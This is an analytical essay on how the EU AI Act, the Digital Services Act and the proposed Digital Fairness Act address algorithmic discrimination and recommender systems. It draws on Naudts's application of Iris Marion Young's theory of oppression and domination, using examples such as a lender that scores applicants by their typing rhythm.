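All five were originally due to apply to hiring and credit systems by August 2026. The EU postponed most of the high-risk rules through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, days before the old deadline. The legislators blamed the delay on late technical standards and slow preparation by member states, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. *Article 113* of the Act contains the new dates. The Commission and national authorities began enforcing other parts of the Act on 2 August, as EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*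 (2026) reported.

Article 10 covers bias that could lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and bias that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The reference to fundamental rights might cover the typists, because the Charter's list of discrimination grounds is open. In practice, it would help them only if a provider thought to check for bias related to typing rhythm.

To check for bias against an ethnic minority, a company generally needs to know who belongs to that minority, and the GDPR restricts the use of such data. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to check for bias in exceptional cases, under strict safeguards. The omnibus moves this permission to a new Article 4a and extends it to deployers and to other AI systems. The European Union gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits or licences. The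 permission already applies, so in December 2026 a lender may use sensitive data to look for bias, but the Act won't yet require the provider of its AI system to look for bias.

Article 27 covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. Before first using a system, they must identify the groups it is likely to affect, the risks to those groups and what to do if the harm occurs, and then notify the authority that supervises the market. The lender would have to make this assessment, but the employer, as an ordinary private company, would not. This gap is odd because losing a job can easily matter more than losing a loan.

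Article 86 lets a person ask what role a high-risk system played in a decision that significantly affects them, and what the main elements of the decision were. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, it also covers cases where a human made the final choice. Article 77 is probably more useful for detecting a pattern, because it gives equality bodies access to documentation on the whole system. If the documents are not enough to show whether there was a breach, an equality body can ask for a technical test. In the hiring example, the body might find that the employer's score excludes far more women than men.

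Both articles are likely to be weaker in December 2026 than the table suggests. They concern high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, along with providers' duties to produce most of the relevant documents. An equality body that asks for a file now may find that nobody has had to write one. A claimant could argue that the Act already lists hiring and credit as high-risk uses, but until December 2027 a company could credibly reply that the classification rules do not yet apply.

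The Act also bans social scoring, in which someone rates people over time by their behaviour or personal characteristics and then treats them badly in an unrelated context, or out of proportion to what they did. The ban has applied since February 2025 and doesn't depend on a protected ground, so it can protect an algorithmic aggregate. It probably wouldn't protect the typists, because the lender collects the keystrokes during a single loan application and uses them for that loan.

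The AI Act's ban on systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026. The legislators described such images as sexual violence, particularly against women. The ban directly addresses harm to a person's standing, without requiring anyone to compare error rates.

Article 50 requires, for example, that people know when they are talking to a chatbot, unless this is obvious. It is less concerned with sorting people. Naudts and colleagues presented a critical perspective on these provisions, "A Right to Authentic Communication?", at the Digital Legal Talks in Utrecht in 2023, before the Act was final. A reader can learn from a label that a machine produced a text or image, but not why the system showed it to them rather than to someone else.

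### Complement or substitute

Deck and colleagues are more hopeful about what the Act can add to equality law. In *Implications of the AI Act for Non-Discrimination Law and Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), they observe that discrimination law deals with individual cases after a system is in use, whereas computer scientists try to reduce unfairness when designing it. They think the Act could bring the two approaches together by making non-discrimination a responsibility at the design stage, though they also see enforcement problems.

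The hiring example supports them. Under Article 10, the provider should discover before selling the program that it has learned from prejudiced recruiters. If the provider misses this, its records may still help a rejected woman in court. The Act doesn't replace her discrimination claim, so it can't leave her worse off on this point.

The typists gain less, because their protection depends on which biases a provider decides to look for. That decision will rest largely on harmonised standards, technical specifications that European standardisation bodies write at the Commission's request. If a provider follows such a standard, authorities presume that its system meets the corresponding legal requirements. If a standard called only for comparisons between men and women, providers could easily overlook other groups.

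The standards are also very late. In May 2023 the Commission asked for them by April 2025. It then extended the deadline to August 2025, and the standardisation bodies missed both dates. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the bodies had published one standard by October 2026, on how providers manage quality, and were still working on the rest.

Naudts's worry about who chooses the metric is strongest here. Naudts and Vedder argue that a law should draw on a plurality of voices and should not arbitrarily exclude groups from having their say. The same should be true of a standard that largely determines what the law requires in practice. A defender could justify giving engineers the technical work on the grounds that parliaments are badly placed to write tests for software and that engineers can revise a standard faster than legislators can amend a regulation. Those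 reasons don't justify letting engineers choose which groups count.

Similar questions arise for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. The Amsterdam Paper, which Naudts co-signed in 2024, is about these models. The Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for them by October 2026. It directs companies to a code of practice instead, but following the code does not give them the same legal presumption.

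The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, investigates complaints about EU institutions. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, she also called for more transparency in the work of the organisations that develop the standards. More openness would help trade unions and equality bodies follow the drafting and object in time. The typists have no organisation to do this for them, so someone involved in the drafting would have to consider their interests.

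## Oppression, domination and the case of recommender systems

The typists have little legal protection and no organisation to speak for them. In *The Digital Faces of Oppression and Domination*, Naudts applies Iris Marion Young's theory of justice to data-driven systems and asks, among other things, whether this makes the typists oppressed.

In *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), Young described injustice by what it stops people from doing. Oppression is a systematic social process that limits some people's self-development by keeping them from learning and using satisfying skills, or from expressing their experience where others will listen. Domination limits their self-determination, because other people set the conditions under which they act. Young thought oppression could persist without a tyrant, through well-meaning people following ordinary rules and habits, so her theory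 suits software that nobody designed to hurt anyone.

### Five forms of oppression

Young distinguished five forms, and thought that any one of them was enough to make a group oppressed.

A group suffers exploitation when its members work under other people's control and mostly for other people's benefit. Naudts applies this to the workers who label data for AI companies. Automated systems reward them by the number of tasks they finish, so they earn more by looking at more violent and sexual material. His example outside employment is Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that promised a basic income for everyone and collected biometric data so that nobody could claim twice. The journalists Eileen Guo and Adi Renaldi reported in 2022 that it had recruited test users in poor communities without properly informed consent, though most of these users were not its intended customers.

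People are powerless when they have no authority over the rules they live or work under. Naudts argues that technology companies listen to engineers, lawyers and ethicists, but not to the people who label the data, whose work is seen as menial. He does not treat every disadvantage as powerlessness. Someone with few digital skills may still have political influence, while a person in poverty often has neither.

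Marginalization excludes people from social life. Boston's Street Bump app used the motion sensors in residents' phones to find potholes. Poorer people were less likely to own a smartphone, and among older residents ownership could be as low as 16%, so the app collected the least data from the people with the fewest resources. Sex workers and political dissidents may have good reasons to stay out of a database, so collecting more data would not always solve the problem. Naudts wants society to consider their interests even if they are missing from the data.

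Cultural imperialism occurs when a dominant group's experience becomes the norm and everyone else counts as a deviation. The airport body scanners are also an example of this, because they can flag transgender travellers as a security threat. They illustrate violence as well, which Young counted as oppression when society tolerates it and its targets learn to expect it. An unnecessary search may annoy any traveller, but a transgender traveller has more reason to expect one and may have to expose their body to a stranger. An audit could measure how often the scanner raises a false alarm for each group, but not what else those travellers face outside the airport, which on Young's theory is what makes the error oppressive.

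Naudts also uses the concept of cultural imperialism to criticise how people talk about AI. He observes that OpenAI trained its models on texts that mainly describe AI as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most tasks, and much less as a technology embedded in society. This language can encourage people to see AI as a long-term threat to human existence. Companies can then exploit this fear to avoid rules on the harms AI already causes, which Naudts calls regulatory capture.

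People who take the threat seriously can reply that they usually ask for more regulation. In *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues warned that humans could irreversibly lose control of AI and that AI could amplify social injustice. They wanted developers to be legally accountable for harms they could have foreseen, and governments to be ready to license exceptionally capable models. A company hoping to escape scrutiny would gain little from such rules, although a large one might welcome licences that smaller rivals couldn't afford. Naudts's remark is a warning about how companies might use the argument, but it doesn't affect whether the argument is right.

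### Power that nobody has to use

Young took her idea of domination partly from Philip Pettit, a philosopher in the republican tradition, which holds that people are unfree when someone else can interfere with them arbitrarily. The standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master may never interfere, but he could, so the slave has to keep him happy. For Young, interference is arbitrary when whoever interferes need not consider the interests or opinions of the people affected.

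Naudts finds the same relationship online. Without strong consumer and data protection laws, a company can change how its algorithm works whenever it likes. Suppose a woman earns her living from videos that a platform recommends. The platform may treat her well for years, but it could halve her audience at any time without giving a reason, so she will probably avoid criticising it.

Domination depends on how much a person would lose by leaving. The video maker would lose her audience, whereas a baker who raises prices without asking anyone has customers who can go to another shop. Domination is therefore most plausible where a service has few real alternatives.

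Other republican writers have drawn similar conclusions about algorithms. Gräf, whom Naudts cites, argues that video portals and search engines dominate users when they limit, replace or create people's options and users have no deliberate control over how they do it. John Danaher shares the concern but points out that a recommender can also increase people's agency, because someone facing a million videos can't choose well without a filter. Young puts more weight than they do on who helped to make the rules. A strictly regulated platform might satisfy a republican who only wants its power checked, but Young would still ask whether the people affected had a say. Pettit also wants citizens to control their laws, so the difference is one of emphasis.

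### Why the typists are not oppressed

On this account the lender dominates the typists, because it doesn't have to listen to them. Naudts still would not call them oppressed. He follows Young in reserving the word for social groups, whose disadvantages are systemic and often have a long history. The philosopher Marilyn Frye described such disadvantages as barriers that together restrict a group's movement. An algorithmic aggregate usually lacks that social position, and its membership may change whenever the program changes.

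For the wider problem, Naudts borrows the term "digital vulnerability" from Natali Helberger and others. It means a universal state of being exposed to those who could exploit an imbalance of power, so it includes everyone in an oppressed group and many people who are not oppressed.

One of the typists is a man with no disability who writes in his first language and happens to type oddly. Another is a migrant who pauses because she is writing in her third. The lender refuses both for the same reason, and both deserve the same chance to contest the decision. But if employers and landlords also turn her away because of her origin, the lender's refusal adds to a pattern that he doesn't face. Naudts thinks society should give more attention and resources to people in her position, because the barriers they face are harder to remove.

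The distinction is less convincing if every lender, employer and landlord buys the same typing score for ten years. The man would then face barriers wherever he went, much as Frye describes. Young held that social groups form and fade, so the man might come to belong to one if people with his typing rhythm found one another and others began to look down on them. If nobody noticed the pattern, he could lose just as much without ever belonging to a social group. Naudts partly allows for this, writing only that members of aggregates "might" lack the social embedding that makes an injustice systemic. He also holds that they have the same claim to self-development and self-determination as anyone else. But classing people as an aggregate still lowers their priority, and the argument for doing that is weak in this case.

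### Asking who decides

Naudts's remedies begin with questions from Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein's book *Data Feminism*, such as who decides, who benefits and whose viewpoint counts as the norm. He wants people throughout an organisation to ask them, so that responsibility doesn't fall to one department. In the lender's case, the lender and its software supplier decide, and they benefit if fewer borrowers default. Nobody asked the applicants for their views.

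He also wants affected people to take part in designing systems, with more support for those who have long been ignored. He knows that companies can fake this, for example by using people's ideas without rewarding them, or by claiming to have heard every view and then changing nothing. So he says the discussion must be able to end in a decision not to build the system. The typists might well say that no lender should score keystrokes. It is less clear who should hold this veto. If the lender keeps it, the typists are still at its mercy, but if every affected group has one, fraudsters could block fraud detection.

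Publicity is meant to make such decisions visible. Naudts wants the law to require companies to document who made which choices, so that outsiders can challenge those choices. Companies also have to listen to these challenges in time. In 2021, Abeba Birhane and colleagues published warnings about harmful content in a dataset from the organisation LAION. In 2023, LAION took down a later dataset, LAION-5B, a huge set of images for training AI, after similar reports.

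Few people have the time or knowledge to challenge every system that affects them, so Naudts wants public institutions to support civil society groups that can bring challenges collectively. He would also keep individual challenges, because people don't always agree with the groups they belong to. The typists would need publicity before they could bring either kind of challenge.

### A public duty for the largest platforms

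In *A Right to Constructive Optimization*, Naudts, Helberger and colleagues (2025) apply Young's values to recommender systems, the software that selects and orders what people see online. Optimising such a system means continually adjusting it towards a chosen goal, which on social media is usually commercial, such as keeping people on the platform longer. The argument grew out of *Toward Constructive Optimisation* (2024), a study that Naudts, Helberger, Marijn Sax and Michael Veale wrote for the European consumer organisation BEUC.

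The four start from the claim that the largest platforms perform a public function. Their recommenders help determine which news, job offers and political messages people see, and who gets an audience, so their design affects people's fundamental rights. The case for a public duty rests more on the platforms' scale and on how hard they are to avoid than on influence alone, since newspapers also have influence and may choose their own stories. The case is also stronger for some platforms than for others. The Digital Services Act (DSA) treats any platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU as very large, including the fashion retailer Zalando, whose recommendations matter much less to democracy than YouTube's. The paper sensibly concentrates on social media.

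The paper argues that if recommenders have a public function, they should promote self-development and self-determination. They can help people discover music, skills and experiences unlike their own, or prevent people from being heard. The paper cites reports by Human Rights Watch and Access Now that Meta's policies silenced voices in support of Palestinians on Instagram and Facebook. Palestinians may be able to argue their case, but this helps them little if nobody sees the argument.

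Self-determination is harder to apply, because every recommender leaves out far more than it shows. Naudts and colleagues therefore want people to have a say in which choices a recommender may influence at all, such as political ones, and under what conditions. An individual opt-out is not enough. A reader can switch off a news recommender that shows a minority only in stories about crime, but the reader's neighbours will still see those stories, and the minority will still be harmed.

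The last premise is that the DSA falls short. It defines a recommender as an automated system that suggests or ranks information, whereas Naudts and colleagues describe a "stack" of technical and organisational layers. *Toward Constructive Optimisation* includes management targets, performance reviews and even hiring in this stack. The broader description seems right, because engineers whose bonuses depend on viewing time have a strong reason to undo a change that makes the feed healthier but less absorbing. Naudts and colleagues also object that the DSA lets platforms treat recommenders largely as private property and set the systems' goals themselves.

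Others see more potential in the existing law. The DSA Observatory's *Reclaiming the Algorithm* describes the DSA as the EU's first legal basis for holding platforms accountable for how recommenders shape the information environment. Cooper and Chapman, in *Making Recommender Systems Work for People*, think the DSA can fulfil its promise if its implementation goes beyond disclosures and default settings and shapes the design of recommenders. The criticism is therefore strongest against the DSA's rules on disclosure and user choice. The DSA's rules on systemic risk already cover the design of recommenders, though platforms make the first assessment of the risks.

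### How the right would change the Digital Services Act

Micklitz, Helberger and colleagues (2024), including Naudts, include a draft of the right in *Towards Digital Fairness*, a summary of their proposals for BEUC. Anyone who designs or runs a recommender would have to take into account the legitimate interests of users and social groups, including marginalised people. Developers and professional deployers would have to prove that they had done so, and companies would have to publish the choices they made.

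Despite its name, the draft describes "less of an enforceable right and more of a legitimate expectation". A user could not sue over a bad feed. The drafters thought it unrealistic to amend the DSA, so they wanted regulators and courts to read its existing articles differently:

| DSA article | What it requires | How the right would change the reading |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Platforms state the main parameters of their recommenders and any options for changing them | The parameters include the economic or social goals, and how the company considered users' interests |
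| 34 | Very large platforms assess systemic risks at least once a year, including risks to fundamental rights | The assessment covers management decisions, and a company that can't show how it involved affected groups is presumptively creating a risk |
| 35 | Very large platforms take measures to reduce those risks | The measures also cover management decisions |
| 38 | Very large platforms offer at least one option for each recommender that doesn't use profiling | The draft has no separate guidance, but the 2025 paper's principle of meaningful choice points to real alternatives |

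A video platform might now tell users that it ranks videos by popularity and each user's viewing history. Under the proposed reading of Article 27, it would also have to disclose that it picks videos to keep people watching, and explain what it did to protect their interests. Article 38 already entitles users to a feed without profiling, such as one that shows the newest videos first. Under the 2025 paper's principles, that feed would not be enough if it were so poor that nobody could reasonably prefer it.

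The reading of Article 34 is the boldest. A platform that consults nobody has not necessarily harmed anybody, and a court could object that the article concerns risks, not failures to consult. The presumption would also reward the staged participation that Naudts warns about, unless regulators checked whether the consultation had changed anything. The presumption would still be useful, because platforms hold most of the evidence of harm.

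### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The BEUC proposals were meant to influence a future Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission proposed on 11 November 2026. The European Parliament and the Council still have to take positions on it, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The proposal would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation, ban manipulative interfaces and let the Commission fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover in some cases. It would start to apply 12 months after entering into force.

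It and the proposed KIDS Act on children's safety online would be the first EU laws to use the term "addictive design" in their operative text, as Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*. Article 17 covers features such as autoplay and endless scrolling. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at the campaign network European Digital Rights, objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the article mostly requires only an off switch. The Commission considered turning such features off by default but rejected this, partly to avoid disrupting business models. Among consultation respondents who wanted EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred that consumers opt in.

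Naudts and colleagues cited the European Parliament's earlier proposal for an opt-in model as one way to put self-determination into practice. The Commission's version gives users less control, and even an opt-in would not give them a say in what a platform optimises for.

The proposal also departs from the idea of digital vulnerability. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the proposal's recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable. But a circumstance counts only if it is grave enough to impair the consumer's judgment. Micklitz and colleagues had proposed treating vulnerability as universal, so that a lonely person scrolling at night would not have to prove that their loneliness met such a threshold.

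The draft right might still fit within the proposed act. It was meant to make a recommender that serves only the company's own metrics count as a breach of professional diligence under the old directive. The proposed act re-enacts the directive's substance, so a regulator could probably make the same argument under it.

### Business freedom and official values

Platforms can object that the right would interfere with their freedom to conduct a business, which Article 16 of the EU Charter protects. Before the DSA's adoption, the technology industry blog Project DisCo argued in *How The Digital Services Act Could Change What Europeans See Online* that limits on product design would harm innovation. It also pointed out that a recommender helps distinguish a company from its competitors.

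Naudts and colleagues accept that business interests matter but deny that they should override other rights. Case law gives this view some support. In *Sky Österreich* (2013), the Court of Justice upheld a rule that required a broadcaster with exclusive football rights to let other channels show short news extracts and to charge no more than the cost of providing access. It held that authorities may limit business freedom in the public interest if the limits are proportionate. A duty to publish a recommender's goals would probably pass that test more easily than a duty to reveal its code. The objection based on business interests is stronger against the 2024 draft, which is not confined to very large platforms and could place a heavy burden of proof on a small shop.

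The worry that officials would end up choosing civic values for everyone is harder to answer. The draft's preamble calls for recommenders that help people become "(better) democratic subjects" and serve their "true considered interests". A government could easily decide that its critics were neither good democratic subjects nor acting in their own true interests. Even the narrower category of addictive design is disputed. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, objects that the category has no clinical basis and that its definition could cover books and television.

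Republican theory makes this worry more pressing, because Pettit fears domination by states as well as by private masters. The Commission enforces the DSA's special duties for very large platforms, and if it could also decide which content was good for democracy, it would dominate users in place of the platforms. Naudts and colleagues recognise part of the danger, since they want to stop political actors as well as companies from abusing control over platforms. They also welcome continuing conflict over what recommenders should do, and Naudts rejects appeals to a "common good" that ask people to set aside their own experience.

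Their proposals are safest where they require a platform to disclose its goals, hear the people affected and offer alternatives. They are riskier where they influence which content is shown. The 2025 paper, for example, raises the possibility of a duty to promote scientific information in a pandemic, but health authorities can be wrong, and such a duty could spread their mistakes. If users could choose among several feeds, neither a company nor an official would have sole control over what they see. But this would do little for the minority in the news example, whose reputation depends on what other people choose to see.
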